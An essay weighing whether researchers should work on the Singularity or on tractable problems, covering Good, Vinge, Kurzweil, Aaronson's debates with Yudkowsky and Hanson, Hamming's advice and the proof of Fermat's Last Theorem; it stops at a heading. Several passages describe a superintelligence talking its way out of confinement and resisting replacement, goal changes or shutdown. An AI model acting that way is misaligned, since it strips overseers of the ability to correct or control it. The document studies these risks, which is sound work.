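# Does the Singularity deserve researchers' attention, or should they work on more tractable problems?

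## What the question asks

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. People usually propose that it would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, so that each generation arrives faster or makes a larger advance. They expect this to produce superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The word goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann, as his colleague Stan Ulam recalled, talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity" past which human affairs could not go on as before.

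If the Singularity is coming, few subjects could matter more to a researcher deciding how to spend a career. But for decades nobody could say how to study it, and most researchers who thought about it went back to problems they could make progress on. People still disagree about whether that was a mistake. They also often misunderstand each other, because "the Singularity" and "working on it" each have several meanings.

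### A feedback loop, a wall and a curve

The idea of the feedback loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine before 2000.

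The argument skips a step, because improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours Good's version, supplied the missing condition in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI safety organisation he helped to found. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process dies out if the average is below one.

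(Speed alone might be enough, without anyone getting cleverer. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter calls this a speed explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats an old piece of arithmetic about it: if computers double in speed with every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers do the research, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Hutter adds that physics probably forbids the infinity, though computers could get very strange long before they hit the limit.)

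Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up Good's loop but used "Singularity" to mean a limit on what people can know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes it as the point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought novelists had met this limit first, because those who extrapolated carefully kept reaching a point beyond which they could not predict, and that point kept getting closer. Yudkowsky illustrates the limit with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person has to play as well as it does. Vinge listed several ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive (AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and improved human biology) and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

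Vinge also drew a useful distinction between two kinds of superintelligence. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-level mind running very fast, while a "strongly" superhuman one differs in kind, and nobody can say much about it. Vinge suggested that if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of dog life might still not add up to one human insight.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He extrapolates from past technological change, which he argues is exponential. People miss this, he says, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He gives the example of a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees them covering less than 1 per cent of the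 water and goes on holiday. After seven doublings, which multiply the pads by 128, he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. By Kurzweil's reckoning, the rate of progress doubles each decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Growth would remain finite throughout, and would appear to be a rupture only to people who had not merged with their machines. Kurzweil expects most of humanity's descendants to merge with theirs.

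Yudkowsky pointed out that these ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to 2099 means projecting it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's claim that progress should speed up once faster minds are doing the research.

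The research worth doing depends on which meaning of "Singularity" we choose. If Kurzweil is right, a careful person with good data can work out roughly when to start worrying. If Vinge is right, studying what happens after the Singularity is a waste of time, but studying the period leading up to it isn't. On Good's account, the first machine in the chain matters a lot because every later machine descends from it.

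### Whether the subject was respectable

For a long time, few academics engaged with the idea of a singularity. According to Hutter's short history, a handful of mathematicians thought about it in the early decades of computing, Kurzweil's books and the internet made it popular in the 2000s, and a respected philosophy journal did not publish a comprehensive treatment until 2010, when one carried a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers.

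Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, ran conference sessions on the Singularity in 2009 and 2010, then co-edited a volume of essays in which known critics replied to the contributors. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found it odd that the criticism "delegitimises the debate". Scientists often disagree in public, but many of these critics held that there was nothing to disagree about. Eden mentions an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites, and a running joke about the "rapture of the nerds". The tone was not rare. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, on a *Scientific American* blog, the interviewer listed Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of smart people who believe "preposterous" things.

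Eden attributed part of the confusion to the word "Singularity." Critics kept attacking the plots of films. Journalists mixed up superintelligent machines, which most writers treat as a danger, with human enhancement, which most writers treat as salvation. Eden found that careful accounts all included acceleration, superintelligence, and a discontinuity in history. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but denies the discontinuity, because he sees nothing on a cosmic scale that distinguishes this step from earlier ones. Eden wanted more ordinary scientific disagreements like this one.

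Eden wrote for a think tank devoted to the subject, so he was not neutral. He reports that nobody in his conference sessions wanted to ignore the risks of AI, but people who did want to ignore them had little reason to come. Still, he seems right that the ridicule was an obstacle. A young researcher had to consider whether the work would make her look like a crank before she could consider whether it would be useful. That worry has mostly gone. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and whether or not he is right, it's hard to call the topic fringe now.

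### Four kinds of work

"Working on the Singularity" can mean trying to bring it about, which Good wanted. He wrote in the abstract of his paper that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he offered a theory of how the brain assembles thoughts as a step towards building one. Vinge also listed projects, such as programs that would combine human intuition with computer power on problems people normally leave to machines.

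It can mean forecasting: Kurzweil's curves, Vinge's window of dates.

Attention to the Singularity can mean working to make it safe. Good's optimism depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and safety work tries to make that condition true. Much of this work is now called alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Vinge doubted that confinement could keep people safe, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would sooner or later talk its way out. He thought built-in rules would work little better, since rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine less capable than its unrestricted competitors.

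Attention to the Singularity can also mean preparing governments, courts and companies, so that they have some idea what to do. Eden wrote his report for policymakers because he feared a "policy vacuum".

An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. The objection that nobody can say when the Singularity will come is a serious problem for forecasters. But the Singularity Institute (the earlier name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) readily admitted that it didn't know the date, and described its job as making the consequences good. It had no interest in predicting the outcome either, because if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no point in trying to change it. The objection that nobody knows how to build such a machine is a problem for builders, and also for safety researchers, who have to make safe a thing they can't yet describe. It matters much less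 to someone drafting rules about who must tell whom when a laboratory gets close to building one.

Some considerations favor one kind of work and count against another. If the machine looks more dangerous, for example, the case for building it soon gets weaker and the case for safety work gets stronger. Vinge believed that competition made the Singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, and that laws against it would only ensure that somebody else built it first. If he was right, trying to prohibit it is pointless, and one more builder adds little. He still thought people could set the initial conditions, though he admitted that nobody might know which ones were right. Almost the only argument against all four kinds of work is that the Singularity won't happen, or is too unlikely to bother with.

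### Anyone, more people, or this person

Even if one of these kinds of work is worth doing, we can still ask whether anyone should do it, whether more people should do it than do now, and whether a particular researcher should. These questions can have different answers. A problem may deserve fifty people and already have sixty. Or it may deserve fifty and have five, but still be the wrong choice for a topologist who has no feel for it and is about to prove something good in topology.

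Whether more people should work on the Singularity depends on marginal value, the good that one more researcher or one more year of work would do. This can be far below the average if earlier researchers took the best problems. Whether a given person should join also depends on comparative advantage, or which work that person can do while giving up the least elsewhere. In *The Singularity Is Far*, for example, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, and concluded that he therefore had less need to. A fair amount of the quarrelling over the years seems to come from people hearing "I won't work on this" as "this is nonsense".

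Many donors and career advisers compare problems using three rough criteria. Importance is how much good would follow if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, picks its causes this way. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses much the same criteria, plus personal fit, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* to estimate what one additional person could do.

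*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) uses lead poisoning as an example. Lead does widespread harm to health and earnings, mostly in poorer countries, so the problem is important. Governments and charities give it relatively little money, so it is neglected. Early evidence suggests that some measures would help in the worst-affected places, so it looks tractable. If every government already ran a large programme against lead, the metal would be just as poisonous, but one more volunteer would make less difference. If nobody knew how to reduce people's exposure, the volunteer might make no difference at all, however many people were ill.

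The Singularity scores very high on importance, at least for anyone who thinks it could happen. For most of its history as an idea, it also scored well on neglectedness, though a field can be neglected because people overlooked it or because everyone who tried got nowhere. Its main weakness is tractability.

### P versus NP

People in this debate have a favourite example of an important but so far hopeless problem, which is P versus NP, a question about what computers can do quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* explains it with a housing problem. A university has four hundred applicants for one hundred dormitory places, and the dean has a list of pairs of students who can't both have one. If a colleague proposes a hundred names, the dean can easily check whether they include any pair on the list. Finding a hundred names from scratch seems hopeless, because there are more possible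 selections than atoms in the known universe. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. The question is whether the two classes are the same. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed it independently in 1971.

There might be a clever shortcut for the dormitory problem that nobody has thought of. To prove that P and NP differ, a mathematician would have to show that every efficient method fails, including those no one has invented. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of such problems would also give fast methods for all the others, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The question is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers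 had regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Fortnow, writing the following week, still did not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime "by man or machine".

In 2008, Aaronson explained why he wasn't spending his life on the Singularity, and the first reason he gave was also his reason for not spending it on P versus NP. Researchers can state P versus NP precisely and know what would count as a solution, but they have no idea how to find one. The Singularity is arguably in a worse position, because researchers haven't agreed on a statement of the problem that would let them recognise an answer.

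## The case for solving prerequisite problems first

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson says that years of thinking about problems like P versus NP changed how he approaches hard questions. When somebody asks how to build a human-level AI or how to stop death, he looks for an easier question that somebody will probably have to answer first. In 2008 he thought researchers still couldn't answer even the "vastly easier prerequisite questions" about AI, so he saw little point in spending his life on the original question.

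He was also reluctant to say how long the hard one would take. He pointed out that mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but that the best of their predecessors couldn't have said how much work remained.

One of his readers, panefsky, replied that companies still write business plans although they can't predict the price of oil. Any big goal breaks up into smaller problems, and that's no reason to give up the goal. This is fair, but it doesn't quite meet Aaronson's point, which is about what to work on this year. A person who has adopted the big goal may still do best to start on one of the smaller problems. (Aaronson did concede to panefsky that AI, like P versus NP, is so hard that nobody knows how hard it is.)

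### Problems with an attack

The mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, gave the best-known general version of this view in his talk *You and Your Research* (1986). He said that nobody at Bell Labs in his day worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and a fortune. He didn't consider these problems important, because nobody had a "reasonable attack" on them. Hamming's idea of importance therefore includes much of what donors now call tractability.

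The biologist Peter Medawar made a similar point in *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), writing that if politics is the art of the possible, research is the art of the soluble. He argued that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his powers, and that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve". He said this was why some of the most important problems in biology weren't yet on anyone's practical agenda. The ecologist Taylor (1991) quotes the passage at length in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*.

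In Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), the evolutionary biologist George Williams answered that he couldn't think of a question worth sending, because it would have to be of great interest and he or someone else would need some hope of solving it.

People who quote Hamming and Medawar to justify modest work tend to leave out part of their advice. Medawar wanted scientists to work on the *most important* of the soluble problems. Hamming used to ask chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later he asked why they weren't working on them. He also said that great scientists keep in mind ten or twenty important problems they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when they find a way to attack one.

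So on Hamming's view, a researcher may set the Singularity aside but should still keep it in mind. Aaronson accepted something similar, telling his readers under *The Singularity Is Far* that he would work on what seemed interesting or important and make a reasonable effort to stay alert to new developments.

### How Fermat's Last Theorem became approachable

Fermat's Last Theorem, which Aaronson only mentions, is a good example of a problem that mathematicians at first had no way to attack and later did. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians then worked on it directly for three and a half centuries. Fermat proved the case n = 4, Leonhard Euler dealt with n = 3, and in the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer proved a large class of prime exponents at once. By the early 1990s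 mathematicians had used computers to check every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many remained.

The route that worked went through a different subject. Given the cases above, it is enough to rule out prime exponents p of 5 or more. So suppose that somebody has found a solution, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey used the numbers in this imaginary solution to write down a curve:

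y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

This is an elliptic curve, which number theorists were already studying for other reasons. Every elliptic curve has a number called its discriminant. For a curve written like this, it is 16 times the product of the squared distances between the roots of the right-hand side, which here are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. The distances are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which by assumption equals cᵖ. The discriminant is therefore 16(abc)²ᵖ, which is nearly a perfect power with a large exponent. Elliptic curves don't normally have discriminants like that, so Frey suspected that this one could not exist.

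To turn the suspicion into a proof, he needed the modularity conjecture, which grew out of ideas that Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had in the 1950s. The conjecture was that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a partner among the modular forms, which are extremely symmetrical functions from another part of mathematics. For nearly every prime, the partner's coefficients give the number of solutions the curve's equation has when numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by that prime. Frey argued that his curve could have no partner. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what was missing from the argument, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. He showed that if Frey's curve had a partner, a modular form of a much simpler type would also have to exist, and mathematicians already knew that none does.

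Anyone who could prove the modularity conjecture would now get Fermat's Last Theorem as well, because the conjecture gives Frey's curve a partner and Ribet's theorem says it can't have one. So the curve can't exist, and neither can the solution that produced it. Andrew Wiles had wanted to prove Fermat's theorem since he was ten, but had put it aside as a student and gone to work on elliptic curves. He heard about Ribet's result over iced tea at a friend's house and gave up his other research to go after it. He announced a proof in 1993, found a gap in it, and repaired the gap in 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. (They proved the conjecture only for a class of curves that includes Frey's, which was enough.)

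Wiles seems to have followed Hamming's advice exactly. His work fits Aaronson's advice slightly less well, because the prerequisite, the modularity conjecture, wasn't easy. In 1986 most number theorists, including Ribet, thought it was out of reach too. Its advantage was that it belonged to an active field with plenty of partly developed tools, many of which Wiles already knew how to use.

Nobody had identified modularity as a prerequisite for Fermat's Last Theorem, either. For about thirty years people worked on it because they cared about elliptic curves and modular forms. A mathematician in 1960 who asked which easier problem had to be solved before Fermat would probably have chosen something like Kummer's work. She would have done better to work on the best soluble problem she could find and watch for developments elsewhere. The people who tried to prove Fermat directly weren't entirely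 wasting their time, since their attempts helped create algebraic number theory, which Wiles's work depended on.

### Whether AI has prerequisites like this

Solving prerequisite problems first makes sense only if researchers can identify those problems, if solving them helps achieve the goal, and if there is time to solve them before the goal is reached another way. Mathematicians almost failed to identify the prerequisites for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. In AI, all three conditions are hard to meet.

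Aaronson's essay doesn't name the prerequisites. He joked that he was devoting his own time to "boring, mundane topics like anthropic quantum computing and cosmological Turing machines", and he didn't claim that these led towards AI. He thought quantum computing would help AI very little. In a 2009 video conversation, transcribed in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he and Yudkowsky agreed that a quantum version of Deep Blue might search twice as many moves ahead, which is useful but a long way from thought. So Aaronson's first reason is a good reason to go into machine learning or neuroscience, but he needs his third, comparative advantage, to justify going into quantum computing.

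Mitchell Porter, a reader of *The Singularity Is Far*, thought that Yudkowsky had already identified some prerequisites. Yudkowsky wanted the first AI able to improve itself past human level to share human moral standards. Porter said that if people and machines each maximised a numerical score for how good an outcome is, researchers could immediately state this goal formally as a required relation between the machine's score and people's scores. People presumably don't work that way, but they must be decision-making systems of some kind, and finding out which kind is a smaller question that researchers could start on. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can state the problem, but leaves open whether answering the smaller question would help solve it.

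Building AI doesn't seem to have required solving the prerequisite problems first. In late 2023, Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that the great advances had come from making neural networks bigger, that the progress had been almost entirely empirical, and that theory still couldn't predict which abilities would appear at which size. Learning theory looked very much like a prerequisite, but it led people who worked on it to expect the wrong thing. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote in the comments that around 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood the theory reasonably well, and that it suggested progress like this should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future.

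The comparison with P versus NP arguably breaks down here, or is at least risky to rely on, because engineers can build a machine that works without knowing why it works, while mathematicians can't establish a theorem without a proof. Vladimir Nesov, arguing with Aaronson in a 2008 comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, said that people could develop an AI "without understanding what to do with it". If so, some questions may have to be answered before the machine can be made safe, but not before it can be built, and nothing guarantees that researchers will answer them first.

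### The other four reasons

Aaronson's remaining reasons mostly depend on the Singularity being a long way off, or on nobody knowing much about it. The further away a goal is, he argued, the likelier people are to find out on the way that it was the wrong goal. He had in mind Kurzweil's hope of uploading human brains to computers. He didn't pretend to know what discovery might make this look foolish, but he gave less and less weight to the absence of counterarguments the further ahead people were looking. He asked whether anybody before 1950 had written predictions about the twenty-first century that didn't now seem quaint. (A reader put forward *Anno Domini 2000*, an 1889 novel by Julius Vogel, a former prime minister of New Zealand. It has women in many of the highest offices, air travel for everyone and politicians with telegraphs on their desks. It also has an Emperor.)

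This reason has some force against people who are working out the details of uploading. It has much less force against people who worry about a machine that nobody can control, because they are trying to avoid an outcome and have no cherished goal that might turn out to be mistaken.

On comparative advantage, Aaronson argued that there was little worth saying about the Singularity in the current state of ignorance, and that others were already saying it well. Nesov disagreed with the second point. He said that no research community even understood the problem adequately, so nobody could claim that others were handling it well.

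Aaronson also slightly undercut his own case. He had real trouble believing only one idea in the Singularity literature, that superintelligent machines would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond that of dogs. Past a certain threshold, every computing machine can simulate every other, though perhaps slowly, and he suspected that people are past it. A superintelligence might then be something like a person thinking ten thousand times faster, and people could follow what it did by replaying history in extreme slow motion. Anna Salamon objected that somebody could probably train mice to carry out any computation too, given a device to record their steps, and nobody would conclude that mice can follow human affairs. Aaronson wasn't sure that anyone could train a rat to do even very simple logic reliably. But if he was right and Vinge was wrong, there ought to be rather more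 worth saying about superintelligence than he allowed.

His fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, which holds that if humanity were going to flourish for billions of years, a person picked at random would be unlikely to live so near the start. After reading the rebuttals and the replies to them, he treated the argument only as a check on optimism.

The fifth was his own experience of AI. At twelve he set out to write a program that would pass the Turing test (by seeming human in conversation) and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He wrote a nice user interface but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he worked as a programmer for the robot football team, where he learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but not much about intelligence. He concluded that the field was making exciting progress but was still very far from its final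 aim. He said that both critics and enthusiasts wrongly assume a field must either be failing or be on course to finish within their lifetimes. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI needed many more centuries or even millennia.

Michael Vassar, another commenter, noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the second reason. People have reached only a few of their goals through centuries of steady work, with progress in every decade, and essentially none through millennia of it. They tend either to reach their goals sooner or to change their minds about them. Aaronson replied by amending the essay to say that he expected centuries or millennia of work provided there were no "black swans", meaning surprises that change the terms of the question. He added that this was far from a safe assumption. This is a large concession, because an estimate that holds only if nothing surprising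 happens is of limited use to someone deciding whether to prepare for a surprise.

### Not knowing how is not knowing when

Yudkowsky made the strongest of the immediate objections in the fourth comment under *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that nobody could predict when a breakthrough in basic research would come, and he thought Moore's law was no help with AI. But he argued that Aaronson was treating this uncertainty as good evidence that the date was distant, when it meant that people had very poor information about the date. Physicists know what it takes to make a star from hydrogen, so they know a shortcut is unlikely, but nobody knew what it took to make an AI. A problem feels hard to anyone who can't see how to solve it, whether the answer is a hundred years away or five. He said flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before they were achieved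 and five years before.

Aaronson disputed the history, saying that physicists in the 1930s quickly saw what was feasible. He said they knew a country could build a bomb if it turned itself into a factory for enriching uranium, but couldn't foresee that a country would do it. Vassar, who had just read a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, answered that as late as 1939 most physicists had thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible, and that Einstein and Fermi were notably resistant to the idea. They didn't settle the matter in the comment thread, but if Vassar is right, the experts got very little warning.

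Aaronson thought that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the phrase "AI's key", because he didn't believe there was a single key. He saw AI as being like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys", where each solution leads to more unsolved problems. If he was right, solving prerequisites is the only way forward and no single discovery will catch people out, whereas if there is one key, somebody might find it next year. In *On being wrong about AI* he claims some credit for having doubted the key, since the advances came from scaling rather than a revolutionary new idea. But the smaller problems didn't take centuries either, because many of them could be solved with the same methods and more computing power.

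William Newman, also in the 2008 thread, estimated the distance. He guessed, from the rough number of genes that control the layout of a baby's brain, that a system able to learn as well as a baby was no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. Designs of that sort usually follow about a decade after the hardware they need becomes affordable. Newman expected affordable hardware within about ten years and saw no reason for the design to lag more than ten years behind it, which would put the machine at around 2028. His premises were shaky, because a genome isn't a design document and brains also learn from bodies and other people. Even so, it was possible to say something about the distance, and his estimate has aged much better than estimates of centuries or millennia.

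The economist Robin Hanson agreed with more of the essay than Yudkowsky did. In *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), he accepted that hand-coded AI looked very hard and far off, and even that Aaronson shouldn't be building AIs. But he argued that people can't choose the order in which things happen, and that the point is to avoid being "blind-sided" by them. He expected AI to come from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer, and he thought this likely within about half a century. He complained mainly that nobody who planned for future poverty, ecology or population took this scenario into account, and less that too few people were trying to make it happen. He thought it deserved more attention than global warming.

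Hanson also said that more study could substantially reduce the ignorance Aaronson complained of, and that good academics avoided the subject mainly because they found it silly, which Aaronson could have helped change.

Hanson was asking for plans, and planning has fewer prerequisites than building. City officials can draw up an evacuation plan without being able to predict floods, but they need to know that the danger is a flood. Aaronson's worry about wrong goals therefore also applies to planning. The AI that arrived was neither hand-coded nor a copied brain, and a government that had taken Hanson's advice in 2008 would have prepared for copied brains running as software. Some of that planning would have been useless, but some would have carried over, such as work on what happens to wages when employers can copy a worker cheaply.

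### Ants, frogs and a basement

In their 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky pressed Aaronson for a timeline. Yudkowsky's own estimate was one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson said a few thousand years seemed more reasonable, but that his "uncertainty is in the exponent", meaning it might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Researchers in the 1960s had supposedly thought of computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, and had since discovered that they were competing with a billion years of evolution.

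According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that somebody who is really uncertain about the exponent should expect the work to take about as long again as it has already taken. One way to get this result is to treat every tenfold range of the project's total length as equally likely and assume that you are asking at a random moment in the project. If the project has run for t years, the chance that it needs at least x more is t / (t + x). AI research had its founding conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so t was 53 in 2009. The formula gives an even chance that the work would take at least another 53 years and only about one chance in twenty that it would take at least another thousand.

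Yudkowsky used this to show that even complete ignorance doesn't lead to an estimate of thousands of years. He didn't recommend it for forecasting, and pointed out that somebody who followed it would still be predicting another century of work two days before the machine arrived. He suggested that Aaronson had felt how hard the problem was and then named a length of time that felt equally impressive. Aaronson said this was basically correct.

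He added that he hadn't meant a strictly even spread over all exponents, only that he couldn't choose between a thousand years and ten thousand. But that range leaves out every date that would have called for action. He came to much the same diagnosis in *On being wrong about AI*. He still didn't know of any principle that would have let him predict what happened, but he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay roughly the same.

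In the conversation, Aaronson also gave a better argument for waiting, which the essay had left out. He said that most technologies come from large numbers of people working all over the world, and he expected to see AI at the level of an ant, then a frog, and then many other stages before anything superhuman. He didn't think it would happen the way Yudkowsky had described, with nine people in a basement doing some mathematics and suddenly producing a superintelligence. If it were going to happen that way, he said, he had no intuition that it couldn't happen within twenty years. A researcher who will see the earlier stages first doesn't need to know when superhuman AI will arrive, and can work on something else until those stages appear.

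But a researcher who waits for AI to reach the level of a frog has to be able to recognise when it has. Yudkowsky thought that AI had already passed the level of an ant and was approaching that of a frog. When Aaronson asked how he judged such things, Yudkowsky said he didn't know. They agreed that there might be a warning sign, but not on whether it had already appeared.

The conversation also gives some idea of what direct work on the problem looked like at the time. Aaronson had just been to a workshop in the Azores where he and some others discussed how to make a superintelligence friendly. One idea was to make it feel guilty. The more serious one was to make it relate to people as people relate to their genes, which have no intelligence but still drive intelligent creatures towards food and sex. Yudkowsky said that genes were a perfect example of how to *lose* control, since people happily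 do things that don't benefit their genes. He also warned against relying on controls such as a sense of duty before anybody has built the mechanisms they depend on. So it was already possible to say something useful about the subject, at least by pointing out mistakes in proposals. That isn't yet an attack in Hamming's sense, however, and Yudkowsky didn't offer one in the conversation.

When a reader complained that it was silly to dwell on an event nobody could predict or plan for, Aaronson defended Yudkowsky in the comments under *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He thought it sensible to be "really, really obsessed" with the Singularity if you believe that it is near and that what people do now has even a fighting chance of changing how it turns out in predictable ways, but he doubted both claims. The year before, he had asked how anyone could know how to prepare for something centuries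 away, or whether preparing might do more harm than good. Nesov had answered that nobody knew it was centuries away, and that people might get only one try.

Around the time of the pandemic, Aaronson did change course when he saw evidence that the first of his doubts was wrong, and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI. By his own account in *On being wrong about AI*, he could have noticed signs of this earlier. In 2014 it struck him that somebody ought to be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason.

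## The case from the size of the stakes

Hamming wouldn't call a problem important until somebody had a way to attack it. People who want researchers to work on the Singularity now tend to start with how much depends on the outcome, then ask how small a chance of helping would still justify the work. Good made such a calculation in 1965. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds, to build one. On those figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

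Good also remarked that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. If the prize might be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, its size is no reason to hurry, but it is an excellent reason to find out what decides the sign. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already suggested that the machines' aim might decide it. He expected machines that design better machines to bring either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". People often quote his line about "the last invention that man need ever make" but leave out its condition that the machine be docile, as Chalmers (2010) does in *The Singularity*.

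### Four premises

Later writers built Good's remarks into something a critic can disagree with step by step. It goes roughly like this:

1. The arrival of superintelligence would be decisive, because how it went would settle most of what people care about, for better or worse.
2. There is a non-negligible chance that it will happen.
3. Work done beforehand can change how it goes.
4. Some of that work can't wait until the machine is nearly here.

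If all four are true, somebody should be working on it now. How many people that means, and which ones, is a further question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest defence of the idea that the Singularity would be decisive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he points out that gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas because of a fairly modest difference in brains. He expects people's fate to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. He also thinks that "we will only get one chance", since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, once called the arrival of superintelligence "the biggest event in human history" and perhaps the last, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand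 the risks* (2025).

Chalmers did the most careful work on whether a singularity will happen. He split the route into three steps: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. For the first step he relied mainly on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. For the second he pointed to continuing advances in computer technology, and for the third he used Good's loop. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, unless a disaster happened, people lost interest or people deliberately prevented it. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, but put the chance of it before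 2100 at over one-half. He wrote that it was worth thinking about how to influence the outcome "if there is even a small chance" of a singularity.

Yudkowsky defends the same premise by challenging people's confidence that they can rule the event out. He opens a draft for a book on global catastrophes by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it" (Yudkowsky, 2006). The abstract of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) says that AI has a history of grand promises and poor results, and that people tend to overestimate how much they know about it. Ignorance doesn't support a high probability, but it does make a very low one hard to defend, which is all the premise requires.

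The claim that work beforehand can change the outcome had the least support. Bostrom's general reason was that people "get to build the stuff", so they could in principle build something that protects human values. Chalmers considered giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He also considered keeping the systems in a virtual world with no way out, but pointed out that this is impossible or at least pointless, because anyone who observes such a world has already let information out of it. He worried that competition would push builders to skip precautions. The work might also prove unnecessary. If Kant was right that a fully rational being is also a moral one, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, who thought a fully rational being could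 want anything at all.

Russell has a more definite proposal, which is to build machines that are uncertain what the true objective is. Most AI systems pursue an objective that somebody has written down, and people are bad at writing objectives down completely. He argues that uncertainty would make machines more deferential and easier to control. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, while an uncertain one can treat someone's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misunderstood something. All of this made it plausible that early work could help, though it didn't show that any particular person's work would.

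### Owls and asteroids

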